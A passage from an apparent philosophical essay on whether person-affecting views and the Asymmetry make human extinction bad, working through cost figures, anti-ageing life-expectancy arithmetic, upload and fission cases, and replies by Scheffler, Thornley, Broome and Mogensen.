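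These figures count only Americans. Cutting 0.1 percentage points from the risk of an event that kills five billion people saves an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. If each victim would lose Lewis's figure of 32.5 years of life, the cost is about $2,500 per life-year, close to the $4,000 from his point figures. The agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates start from very different risks.

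The catastrophe Shulman and Thornley consider also need not cause extinction. The present-people view can justify a large effort against nuclear war and pandemics, but it gives no separate reason to ensure that somebody survives. For example, a refuge designed to help civilization recover would do little for most people alive now, so Shulman and Thornley think a government should build one only if its citizens are willing to pay for it. They still expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk of permanent collapse or extinction almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad.

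### Which people count

So far we have assumed that the catastrophe happens within the lifetimes of people alive now. If it happens later, person-affecting views differ on how bad it is, depending on whose welfare they count.

On the present-people view, the harm of extinction shrinks as present people die. Lewis observes that spending a billion dollars in 2028 would be less valuable than spending it in 2018, because some of the people who counted in 2018 will have died and people born since then don't count. If everyone dies in 100 years, hardly anyone alive today will still be living, so the loss is close to zero. Lewis also imagines a bomb with a 1,000-year timer. On this view, planting it would harm no one who counts, even though it would kill billions of people.

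The view that counts necessary people was meant to avoid this result. If the same people will be alive in 100 or 1,000 years whatever anyone does now, their deaths count in full, though the children they would have had still do not. But one commenter on Lewis's post objected that the small side effects of any choice change the identities of everyone not yet conceived. A person who plants a bomb slightly changes her own day, then other people's. After 1,000 years, probably nobody alive would have existed if she had stayed at home, so her victims are not necessary people.

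The table assumes that eight billion people with 40 good years left are alive at each date.

| Whose welfare counts | Everyone dies now | Everyone dies in 100 years | The bomb explodes in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 320 billion | Close to 0 | 0 |
| Necessary people, if the choice does not affect who is born | 320 billion | 320 billion | 320 billion |
| Necessary people, if the choice changes who is born | 320 billion | Close to 0 | 0 |

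*Life-years lost, counting only the people on each view*

Lewis agreed that this problem is hard to solve. His impression was that people who like person-affecting views would rather look for a solution than accept that a long enough delay changes the moral character of a destructive act. They also want to keep the ordinary belief that climate policy and town planning matter for people not yet born. He added that caring only about one's own contemporaries may be self-defeating, because every generation could be better off if each looked after the next.

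The commenter suggested one solution, which is to compare the people who fill the same places in each history rather than particular individuals. On this approach, a bomb that kills eight billion people is bad because whoever is alive then would otherwise have lived longer. Like the common verdict on Clare's choice of when to conceive, this abandons Parfit's narrow principles without valuing extra people.

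Another approach is to compare the explosion with a history in which someone plants the bomb and it fails to go off. The same people are alive on the day in both histories, but each loses 40 years of life if the bomb explodes. The explosion is therefore worse for them, even if planting the bomb was not. People who hold a person-affecting view can say that extinction in 1,000 years would be very bad when it came, provided that their view counts the people alive then. They will find it much harder to explain why anyone today should act to prevent it, if acting changes who those people are.

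Another view counts everyone who will actually exist, including people whose existence depends on the choice. This makes the badness of extinction depend on whether it happens. If humanity continues in the worked example, the 100 billion later people exist and so count, and continuing is better than the sudden catastrophe by 7,180 billion life-years. If the catastrophe happens, those people never exist, and the loss is 320 billion life-years. The catastrophe is therefore about 22 times as bad if someone prevents it as if no one does. Someone deciding whether to prevent it would have to know what she will do before she could know how much is at stake.

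### What a contractualist can object to

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position without adding up welfare. She uses contractualism, the moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to others by principles that they could not reasonably reject. People can reasonably reject a principle only because of what living under it would be like for them, not because the world would contain less of something valuable.

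She considers four reasons for thinking that human extinction would be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. If a person is never born, there is nobody to complain about it. The loss of civilization might matter to someone who loves it, but then the complaint belongs to that person rather than to civilization itself.

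The verdict then depends on how humanity ends. Killing everyone would be wrong even if it were painless, because each victim could object to losing their life. Secretly sterilizing everyone would cause no early deaths, but people who wanted children, or who couldn't bear the thought of being the last generation, could still object to it. If everybody freely decided to have no children and nobody minded, the end of humanity would wrong no one. If an asteroid that nobody could have stopped killed everyone, the harm would be immense, but nobody would have done anything wrong.

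That last case shows a limit of the argument. Contractualism is a theory of what people owe to one another, so one could accept everything Finneron-Burns says about wrongness and still think that a childless ending would be a far worse outcome than survival. Scanlon's version also compares complaints one person at a time instead of adding them together, so it is poorly suited to measuring how much worse it is to kill eight billion people than one billion. Her exclusion of people who will never be born can also be challenged. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) deny that anything inherent in contractualism requires it.

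### Living as the last generation

The psychological harm might be greater than it first appears. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what people care about depends on others living after them, which is all he means by "afterlife".

Scheffler first asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects that few people would be indifferent. A cancer researcher might well give up, because a cure may be decades away and would then help people only briefly. Much other work in science, politics and construction also depends on distant results or lasting benefits. Artists and scholars might wonder whom they were working for. Yet the prospect of her own death does not normally discourage the researcher, even if she expects no cure in her lifetime.

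The asteroid would also kill people's friends and children, which would be enough to explain their horror. Scheffler therefore turns to the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can live out a full life, but no more people will be born. James describes widespread apathy and depression, with even sex and music losing much of their appeal. Scheffler doesn't rely on the details of her account, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them.

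Scheffler concludes that people's selfishness is surprisingly limited, because in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to them than their own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and people don't treat this as an emergency. If his conjecture is correct, they would be much more disturbed to learn that no more strangers will be born. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023), which disputes his argument, points out that people's behavior can give the opposite impression, that they hardly value future generations at all.

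Scheffler considers some simpler explanations. People might be reacting to a sudden change in what they expected, but he doubts that a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would feel any more confident about its pursuits. They might also fear growing old with nobody to produce food or look after them. He agrees that this is part of the explanation, but thinks the prospect would still be a catastrophe even if robots could keep everyone comfortable. Scheffler admits that nobody can verify these predictions about an imaginary world.

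For a person-affecting view, it matters whether people's activities would actually lose value or would only seem to them to have lost it. Scheffler's conjecture directly supports only a claim about attitudes, that things would matter less to people who had lost confidence in the future. But he thinks people also tacitly believe that the value itself depends on there being a future. They would not think it a good solution to take a drug that made them falsely believe humanity would survive. He finds it plausible that the value of cancer research does depend on there being a future, but is less certain about the study of Bulgarian military history.

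If the harm lies only in people's attitudes, extinction does this kind of harm only to people who see it coming, and a sudden catastrophe that nobody expects does none. If the harm is a loss of value, people whose work depended on the future lose something even if they never find out. Either way, the childless world in the worked example is no longer free of harm. If each remaining year is worth a quarter less on average, the eight billion people lose the equivalent of 80 billion good life-years, a quarter of what they would lose in a sudden catastrophe. That would be an enormous harm, though still small compared with the 6,860 billion net life-years that the total view adds. Humanity might only be able to postpone this harm, since some generation will have to be the last.

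Scheffler names exceptions. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship might matter more. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, replying to his lectures, thought people could keep more than he supposed. Gray (2017) suggests in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* that Scheffler's two scenarios might leave value and meaning largely intact.

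In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman focuses on how people ought to react, since they could despair without good reason. He imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it or discuss it afterwards. While carving it, she learns that there will be no more generations. Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value the sculpture less, because the same guests will enjoy it just as much. He also argues that most people's work and hobbies are aimed at people who already exist. A chef or a nurse would still have people to serve, although teachers and pediatricians would run out of children.

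Those who did lose their life's work could take up something else. Timmerman compares them to a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, learn that it burned down the night before their visit, and then have a better holiday than the one they had planned. The comparison is less convincing for someone who wanted above all to be a parent, and it assumes that society stays calm and keeps functioning. But Timmerman needs only the claim that being among the last people need not make someone's life worse overall, and Scheffler's conjecture about how people would feel is not enough to refute it.

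Timmerman thinks people could reasonably lament the end of humanity even if it were bad for nobody overall. One of his reasons is that the universe would contain much less good than they had expected, but someone who holds a person-affecting view cannot give that reason. His other reason is compatible with such a view. People who had arranged their lives around having children would have made their sacrifices for nothing, and could regret this even if they went on to live well.

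## The long lives that extinction would take from present people

The worked example assumes that everyone alive now would live 40 more years, which is a fair average as long as people go on ageing. If medicine could stop ageing while they were still alive, many of them might live for centuries more. Extinction would then be a much greater loss on the present-people view, even though that view would still not count new people.

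### Bostrom's one percent

Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003, at the end of *Astronomical Waste*. He first supposes that nobody then alive will live long enough to use much of the wealth of space. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of roughly six billion people. He considers this a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. A utilitarian who cares only about existing people should therefore treat preventing extinction as a very important goal but not a dominant one, and should work on whichever problem she is best placed to help with.

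Bostrom thinks the supposition is too confident, because medicine might halt ageing within a natural lifetime. Many technologists thought this fairly likely within several decades, but he doesn't rely on their forecasts. He argues that nobody should put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1 percent, because technological forecasting has such a poor record. Success might give living people billions of years of experience in far better conditions than today's, so even a 1 percent chance of it could be worth an astronomical amount to them.

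If so, speed matters as well as safety on a person-affecting view, because people alive now have to survive until the benefits arrive. Suppose that the technology is certain to come unless humanity dies out first. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would deprive about 600 million people, or 7.5 percent of everyone now alive, of their chance of a long life. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save only 1 percent of people now alive in expectation. On the total view, it makes no difference who eventually settles the galaxy, so the same reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

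### How likely anti-ageing would have to be

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen estimate how long people would live if they stopped ageing, which Bostrom does not. They also ask when a person's own far future, which they take to begin 100 years from now, should matter more to that person than the next century.

People who took a treatment that stopped ageing would still die from accidents and some illnesses. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume that these people would die at the same rate as Americans aged 30 did in 2019, which was 0.13 percent a year. At a constant death rate, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, or about 770 years. About 27 percent of people would live another 1,000 years, but only about two in a million would live another 10,000. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gets an average of 1,400 years by using the death rate of healthy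 20-year-olds.

Adding up the chances of being alive after one year, two years and so on up to 100 gives 93.7 expected years in the next century. That leaves about 675.5 years after it. Without the treatment, a 30-year-old American can expect about 50 more years, all of them in the next century. If *q* is the chance that the treatment works and the person receives it, the far future makes up the larger part of her expected life when

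675.5*q* > 93.7*q* + 50(1 − *q*).

The left side is the number of years she can expect after the next century, and the right side is the number she can expect during it. Collecting the terms gives 631.8*q* > 50, so *q* must be greater than 7.9 percent.

| Chance that the treatment works for her | Expected years in the next century | Expected years after that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50.4 | 6.8 |
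| 8 percent | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| 25 percent | 60.9 | 168.9 |
| 100 percent | 93.7 | 675.5 |

At Bostrom's 1 percent, stopping ageing adds only about seven years to a person's expected life. In the worked example, this would raise the loss to living people from 320 billion life-years to about 380 billion, which is not astronomical. His conclusion depends on lives far longer than 770 years.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also ask when a person's far future would overwhelm their near future, meaning it would contain at least 10,000 times as many expected years of life. At an annual death rate of 0.13 percent, even someone certain to benefit from anti-ageing treatment would expect only about seven times as many years in the far future as in the near future. To reach 10,000 times as many, their annual risk of death would have to fall to about one in a million, which implies a life expectancy of about a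 million years. If the treatment had only a 10 percent chance of working, the risk would have to fall to about one in 5.5 million.

The 770-year figure also excludes deaths from wars and global catastrophes. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction in the next 100 years. If that danger continued at the same rate, it would add about 0.18 percentage points to the annual risk of death, and people who had stopped ageing would be more likely to die in human extinction than from all other causes combined. Their life expectancy would fall to about 320 years, and the 8 percent threshold would rise to about 25 percent.

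Trials of one possible approach have only just begun. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an ophthalmologist injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The treatment uses three of the four genes that can return adult cells to an embryo-like state. Its developers left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and aim to make cells younger without returning them fully to that state. According to 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026), a Chinese news report, two of the first three patients showed early signs of better vision and none had serious side effects. A safety committee has approved tripling the dose for the next group.

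Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, and making cells younger in one eye is a long way from stopping ageing throughout the body. The results make a 1 percent chance easier to defend, but we can't use them to tell whether the chance is 2 percent or 8 percent. Gustafsson and Kosonen also mention that treatment might have to begin very early in life, in which case it would come too late for today's adults.

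### What longer lives would change

If present people might live for centuries, even a distant extinction could still harm them. This changes the result for the bomb with a 1,000-year timer, which seemed to harm nobody who counts on the present-people view. If all eight billion people now alive stopped ageing and had an annual death rate of 0.13 percent, about 2.2 billion of them would still be alive when the bomb exploded. Each would lose another 770 years on average, or about 1,700 billion life-years in total. That is more than five times the loss in the original example of a sudden catastrophe today.

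Long lives would not support Parfit's judgment about 99 and 100 percent deaths, however. If each person killed loses 770 years instead of 40, the difference between peace and 99 percent deaths is still 99 times the difference between 99 and 100 percent. It could be much larger, because a war that killed 99 percent of people might also end research on ageing. Suppose that everyone would have had 770 more years in peace, but that the 80 million survivors of the war have only 40. The war then takes about 6,157 billion life-years, and killing the survivors would take only another 3.2 billion. Longer lives make extinction worse for living people, but they also make any other catastrophe worse if it keeps people from reaching the treatment.

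The prospect of long lives also changes the comparison with global health less than one might expect. A child whom a charity saves from malaria might live to benefit from anti-ageing treatments too, and has a better chance of doing so than most adults. This prospect makes it more valuable to save people from malaria as well as from extinction, and both become more important relative to work that improves lives without lengthening them.

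Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that long lives would also affect the implications of theories that do not add up welfare across people. If we should minimize the strongest individual complaint, that complaint would come from whoever had the most life to lose. Someone who gives priority to her family and friends would have reason to care about the far future if those people might be alive in it.

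### Uploads and copies

A life expectancy of a million years probably requires something less fragile than a human body. Cryonics, which means storing a brain or body at very low temperature after death in the hope of reviving it later, might help some people reach a time with better medicine. But an accident could still destroy a revived brain, so living that long would still require a yearly risk of death of about one in a million.

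Gustafsson and Kosonen see more promise in uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. A simulation that is not conscious presumably has no welfare, so its survival would do the person no good. A conscious simulation might continue for a very long time, but whether those years would be worth anything to the original person depends on what matters in survival.

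On physical theories, a person survives only if they keep the same brain, or enough of it, so destroying the brain and running a simulation of it would be as bad as death. Psychological theories require an overlapping chain of memories and other mental connections, which an upload could continue. Another theory requires a continuous stream of consciousness. The philosopher Barry Dainton suggests that the stream might continue if surgeons gradually replaced the brain with silicon parts that did the same job.

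Even on a psychological theory, a very long simulation may have limited value for the person as she is now. Suppose that the upload retains 99 percent of its psychology each year, and that she should care about each later year in proportion to how much of her present psychology remains. The weights 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on never add up to more than 99, so even an endless future would be worth no more to her than 99 years with full psychological connection. The upload would have to retain 99.9999 percent each year for the far future to be worth 10,000 times as much as the next century.

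The same point weakens the argument from anti-ageing, since people forget things and change even in the same body. At 99 percent annual retention and a 0.13 percent annual death rate, about two-thirds of the value of an ageless person's future would fall in the next 100 years. The 8 percent threshold therefore depends on caring as much about oneself in 500 years as about oneself next week. Many people do not expect to care that much, though someone might hold that an unbroken chain between present and future selves is enough for the future self to matter fully, however little that self remembers.

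Copying could overcome this limit. A computer that can run one simulation of a person can run many, and Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the person should add up the welfare of all her simulations, weighted by the strength of her connection to each. They compare one simulation that lives happily for four years with two that live equally happily for three years each. To show that the pair is better for her, they add a third option, in which one simulation lives for four years and another for one. Adding the one-year simulation doesn't seem to make things worse for her. Moving from this third option to the pair then takes one year from one simulation and gives two to the other. If both steps are acceptable, two three-year lives are better for her than one four-year life.

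The number of copies might then grow faster than her connection to them fades. If every simulation split into two each year, and each new one retained 90 percent of the previous psychology, the number of copies weighted by their connection to her would grow by 80 percent a year until computing power ran out. This is how Gustafsson and Kosonen arrive at a future whose value far exceeds that of the next century. Their argument requires a theory on which mental continuity matters and can branch, and a rule that adds up the branches. A rule that averages the branches would count two three-year simulations as only three years. On a theory that requires a person to have a single continuer, splitting is a kind of death and the copies add nothing.

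The addition rule implies that having an enormous number of copies whose lives are barely worth living would be better for a person than having a few copies with wonderful lives. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this implication, which resembles the one that led Parfit to reject the total view.

### Necessary people in astronomical numbers

Some writers on the long-term future have questioned the assumption that necessary people, those who will exist whatever we do, will be few and will soon be dead. This assumption is why person-affecting views seem to make the far future unimportant. If existing people lived long lives, they would have more time in which to gain or lose, and if they branched, they would have more continuers. There might also be very many necessary people if distant aliens exist.

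The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and nothing we do on Earth can affect its far side before light from here could reach it. Any aliens born there before then will exist whatever we do now. Once signals or ships from Earth arrive, even small disturbances will begin to change who is born later. But if aliens live for centuries or longer, those already alive at first contact could gain a great deal from a civilization descended from ours. Their interests might make humanity's survival enormously valuable as a means, though our descendants' lives would still not count for their own sake.

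This argument depends on many long-lived aliens existing and on our descendants treating them well. If our descendants would conquer or exploit them, human extinction could be better for these necessary people. The argument also requires counting people who are not yet alive, so it has little force on the present-people view.

### Thornley's dilemma

The possibility of branching also creates a problem for person-affecting views. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines that surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues in each of them. The numbers below represent welfare, and Anna's cover her life before any split.

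| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Someone with a person-affecting view must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose good lives give no reason to create them. If both are extra, only Anna's 70 counts in favor of Split A, so many such views forbid the split and the rest at least permit Anna to refuse it. Yet Split A seems much better for her. If only Lefty survived, Anna would have a wonderful future, and it is hard to see how she could be harmed if Righty survived too. Treating only one of them as extra would be arbitrary, since the two halves are alike in every relevant way.

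Giving each of them half weight avoids this arbitrariness but ranks Split C below not splitting, with a total of 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 rather than 80. But Thornley argues that Split C is better for Anna than not splitting, and it is also good for everyone else. Split B would give her 10 + 90 = 100 if only Lefty existed, and adding Righty's modestly good life does not seem to make it worse. Split C is better still, because its welfare is greater and more equal.

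The remaining answer is to count Lefty and Righty fully, as continuers of an existing person. If people can split, a person-affecting view that adds up welfare then has the same large implications as the total view. Thornley imagines humans who divide every 70 years, so that the present generation's continuers could live 10^17 wonderful lives before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. By his figures, eight billion people would have to give up almost everything good in their current lives to raise the chance of this future by 0.0000008. That number seems to be ten times too large, because eight billion divided by 10^17 is 0.00000008.

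Defenders can reply that the people who make this sacrifice also stand to gain from it. Thornley finds little comfort in that, since the sacrifice is still enormous and success is still very unlikely. Whether the reply works depends on why someone held a person-affecting view. If she wanted to avoid sacrifices for remote benefits, Thornley has shown that her view doesn't guarantee it. But someone who wanted every benefit to be a benefit to someone can keep her view, and she may accept that extinction would be astronomically bad for beings who divide.

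In a harder case from Thornley, we must either relieve one person's suffering or split someone else to produce another happy continuer. If the continuer's welfare would be slightly greater than the relief, a view that adds up benefits requires the split. This seems much like neglecting the sick to make more happy people, which person-affecting views were supposed to forbid. A defender could give priority to people who are badly off, but so could someone who counts everyone. Present-day humans cannot divide, so the dilemma doesn't increase the harm of extinction for them, but it would matter a great deal if uploading became possible.

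### Whether extra years keep their value

Longer lives might not be proportionately better. The philosopher Larry Temkin worries that an extremely long life would become boring, and reports that he no longer gets much pleasure from his favorite rock music because he has played it so often. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that he try new music. Their reply is reasonable for the first few centuries, but it hardly shows that the ten-thousandth century would be as good as the first.

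Many people would also value an extra decade more if they had 30 years left than if they had 1,390. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom models this with a typical figure from health economics, on which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. By this formula, 770 years would be only about nine times as good as 40 years, despite being about 19 times as long. A million years would still be about 1,800 times as good as 40, so a 1 percent chance of living that long would be worth about 18 ordinary remaining lives.

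The result changes completely if there is an upper limit on how much a future can be worth to one person. If no future, however long, can be worth more than ten times the 40 good years people now expect, a 1 percent chance of the best possible future is worth at most four good years. Bostrom recognized in 2003 that his conclusion that the stakes are astronomical assumed that extra years and greater mental powers do not lose value too quickly. He noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less, but thought future technology might offer better ways of turning resources into welfare. This objection is weaker against the total view, because that view adds up the value of different people's lives, and each person would be enjoying things for the first time.

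### Small chances and the option to wait

A 1 percent chance is large enough to matter, since people insure their houses against smaller risks, but an individual decision changes it only slightly. On Lewis's assumptions, spending a billion dollars in a year reduces that year's extinction risk by one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that survivors will live for a million years or more, the spending improves each person's chance of such a life by one in 100 million. Someone might reasonably refuse to base a decision on so small a probability, however good the possible outcome. Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that people who depart from maximizing expected value would accept each trade in a series that leaves them worse off overall. Followers of the total view have the same dispute over astronomical populations, so it does not favor either side.

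Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss a stranger reason for expecting a normal lifespan. If you treat the present moment as a random sample from your whole life, finding yourself in the first 40 years is much less surprising if you will live to 80 than if you will live to 770. On this reasoning, someone who began with an 8 percent credence in living to 770 should reduce it to below 1 percent. But a person born in 1986 would be 40 in 2026 whether she went on to live to 80 or to 770, so it is doubtful that her age is evidence against the longer life. Gustafsson and Kosonen do not find the standard replies to such arguments fully satisfactory here.

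One published reply to Gustafsson and Kosonen is that people can wait to prepare for a very long life. Anyone alive now will learn within an ordinary lifetime whether ageing has a cure, and can start planning for the next thousand years then. Preparing too early could waste part of the only life they get, while waiting does little harm. This seems right about savings and careers, but it does not apply to death, which would remove the option of taking the treatment later. The reply makes an exception for death and irreversible injury.

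Waiting also does not reduce the harm of extinction. A person killed in her first century loses her second even if she has made no plans for it. People who are already old cannot wait as long, because the treatment may come too late for them unless someone speeds up the research. The reply's author would call such research ordinary planning for the next few decades, not longtermism, but it could determine how many present people would lose centuries of life in an extinction.

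## Whether the Asymmetry makes extinction good

Unlike the present-people view, which leaves out everyone who might live later, the Asymmetry leaves out only their happiness. In the worked example, anyone who accepts it has to count the billion miserable lives against humanity's continuing, but cannot count the other 99 billion lives in its favor. Several philosophers have inferred that the Asymmetry makes extinction desirable.

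### The argument from future misery

In 2004, Nils Holtug gave a clear version of the argument, which Knutsson (2015) quotes at length. Holtug imagines that the last few inhabitants of the Earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and will be equally happy either way. He supposes that perhaps one in 100,000 of the billions who might follow would be miserable. On the Asymmetry, their misery counts against creating them, but "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". It would therefore be better for humanity to die out, which Holtug finds hard to believe. In *Do not go gentle* (2021), Mogensen cites R. I. Sikora (1978) and Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) for the same argument.

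Holtug's last generation loses nothing by having no children, so a single miserable descendant would be enough to support his conclusion. But when a catastrophe kills people, the years of life they lose count against it. The table totals the worked example, assuming that later happiness has zero value.

| Outcome | Good life-years left to people alive now | Later life-years of misery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
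| Nobody has children | 320 billion | 0 | 320 billion |
| Humanity continues | 320 billion | 70 billion | 250 billion |
| Sudden catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, a childless ending is the best outcome and a sudden catastrophe is the worst. The catastrophe takes away 320 billion years of life and prevents only 70 billion years of misery. It would be better than humanity continuing if it prevented more than about 4.6 billion miserable lives, which at 70 years each would total slightly more than 320 billion years.

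That is 4.6 percent of the later people in the example. If the share stayed at 1 percent, the catastrophe would be better once the later population exceeded 457 billion, which is small compared with most estimates of how many people might live. Greaves and colleagues expected 100 trillion. If 1 percent of them, a trillion people, were miserable, their misery would outweigh the loss to everyone now alive by more than 200 to 1. Holtug's rate of one in 100,000 would be too low with 100 trillion people, but high enough with the 10^16 in Bostrom's estimate for life on Earth.

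The threshold also depends on how bad the miserable lives are. The example values each miserable year at −1, as bad as a good year is good. If each were worth −5, the original billion miserable people would be enough to make the catastrophe the better outcome.

This argument differs from the better-known objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. Mogensen cites R. N. Smart's 1958 case of a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so a negative utilitarian seems forced to prefer using the weapon. The Asymmetry does not have this implication, because the happiness of living people counts in full and a new life counts against an outcome only if that life is bad on the whole. Both arguments leave out animals, whose suffering might continue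 or increase without us.

### Incommensurable outcomes

The sums in the table assign a happy life a value of exactly zero. That assumption leads to a contradiction, as the case of the person added at level 5 or level 100 showed, so neutrality cannot mean this. Defenders of neutrality say instead that a world with an extra happy person and a world without her are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

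Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, illustrates incommensurability with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France. The student can stay with his mother, who desperately needs him, or go to Britain to join the Free French. The two choices serve such different values that perhaps neither is better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly safer crossing to Britain, would make it better than the other, but a safer crossing seems unlikely to settle the student's problem. Similarly, someone who thinks adding a happy person is neutral can hold that adding her would still be neutral if she were somewhat happier.

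Broome accepts that this avoids the contradiction but finds another problem. In the version of Broome's example that Mogensen uses, numbers represent lifetime welfare and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Original person | Added person |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | – |
| Modest addition | 5 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 |

Neutrality implies that Modest addition is not worse than Alone. Equal shares contains the same two people as Modest addition, with more total welfare and no inequality, so nearly everyone would call it better. If Alone were better than Equal shares, it would also be better than Modest addition, which contradicts neutrality. Equal shares is therefore not worse than Alone.

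But Equal shares differs from Alone in only two ways. The original person is worse off, perhaps because he lives 60 years instead of 80, and a second person exists and has a good life. The harm is bad and the addition is supposedly neutral, yet the two together are not bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

Broome thinks that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, a claim Johann Frick has named the Decomposition Principle. Broome therefore rejects neutrality, while Frick, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jacob Nebel reject the principle. Mogensen's reply to Holtug is based on the difficulty of accepting both neutrality and the principle.

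### Mogensen's reply

Holtug infers that because some of the added lives are bad and the rest are neutral, adding them all is bad. Mogensen points out that this inference applies the Decomposition Principle. People who accept the Asymmetry already have a strong reason to reject that principle, so a critic cannot use it to work out what the Asymmetry implies.

Mogensen also has a direct argument, which he credits to Tomi Francis.

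| Outcome | Original person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that *Nobody added* is not better than *Two modest lives*. Moving from *Two modest lives* to *One bad life and one good* makes the second person worse off by 2 and the third person better off by 4, which Mogensen considers an improvement. If it is, *Nobody added* cannot be better than *One bad life and one good*, because it would then also be better than *Two modest lives*.

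The same steps apply to a childless ending in the worked example. Suppose that 100 billion people follow the present generation, each with a life worth only one good year. Neutrality implies that this outcome is not worse than the childless ending. Now suppose instead that these people have the lives described in the example. A billion of them fall from +1 to −70, losing 71 billion life-years, and 99 billion rise from +1 to +70, gaining 6,831 billion. If that is an improvement, humanity's continuation is not worse than a childless ending. It is not better either, because under neutrality it would not be better even if everyone who came later were happy.

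Someone could reject the step where a few people become miserable and many others become happier. The corresponding change in Broome's example made people more equal, but this one makes them less equal. A person who thinks that no amount of happiness for some can compensate for misery in others will say that the change makes things worse. She can then accept the Asymmetry and also think extinction desirable, but her conclusion depends largely on her belief about compensation. Mogensen needs to claim only that someone who accepts the Asymmetry may allow such trade-offs, because he is denying that the Asymmetry by itself makes extinction better.

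He makes a similar objection to David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar holds that the pain in a life is a disadvantage compared with never existing, while the pleasure is not an advantage. If Davina lives through one blissful period worth +5 and one of mild suffering worth −1, Benatar concludes that it would have been better for her never to exist. But he grants that a life with some pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. A life of two periods worth +1 each would be such a life, and Davina's seems better than that one. If so, her life is not worse for her than never existing, even if its pain is bad and its pleasure only neutral by that comparison.

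### Whether neutrality also cancels the deaths

Greedy neutrality can also cancel good things, so anyone who uses Mogensen's reply will find it hard to say that a sudden catastrophe would be worse than survival. The following test uses Broome's premises, but it is not his own.

| Outcome | Person alive now | First later person | Second later person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | – | – |
| Survival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
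| Happier successors | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Extinction kills the person alive now, who would otherwise have reached 5. Happier successors has the same three people as Survival and a total of 21 instead of 15, so suppose it is better than Survival. It differs from Extinction only by having two extra happy people, so by neutrality it is not better than Extinction. But if Survival were better than Extinction, Happier successors would be better than Extinction too. Survival is therefore not better than Extinction, even though everyone in it has a good life and the person alive now avoids an early death.

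The worked example gives the same result. Imagine that all eight billion people now alive die at once, but the same 100 billion later people still exist and have 140 good years each. That makes 14,000 billion good life-years, compared with a net 7,180 billion if humanity continues as in the example. If this outcome is better than humanity's continuation, then continuation is not better than the catastrophe. The argument only compares outcomes, so it doesn't matter that nobody could bring this one about.

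The resulting ranking is odd. A childless ending is better than a sudden catastrophe, because the same eight billion people exist in both and live longer in the childless one. But humanity's continuation is not better than the catastrophe, even though those people live just as long as in the childless ending and also have descendants. The present-people view implies that continuation is better than the catastrophe by 320 billion life-years, but this no longer follows once we add the Asymmetry and greedy neutrality.

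One can avoid this by denying that Happier successors is better than Survival, since Happier successors leaves one person at 1 when everyone could have had 5. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) admits a similar weakness in one of his examples, where each existing person loses a great deal and each of many added people gains only a little. That worry does not apply to the enlarged worked example, where each present person loses 40 years and each later person gains at least 70. A strong concern for the worst off would still apply.

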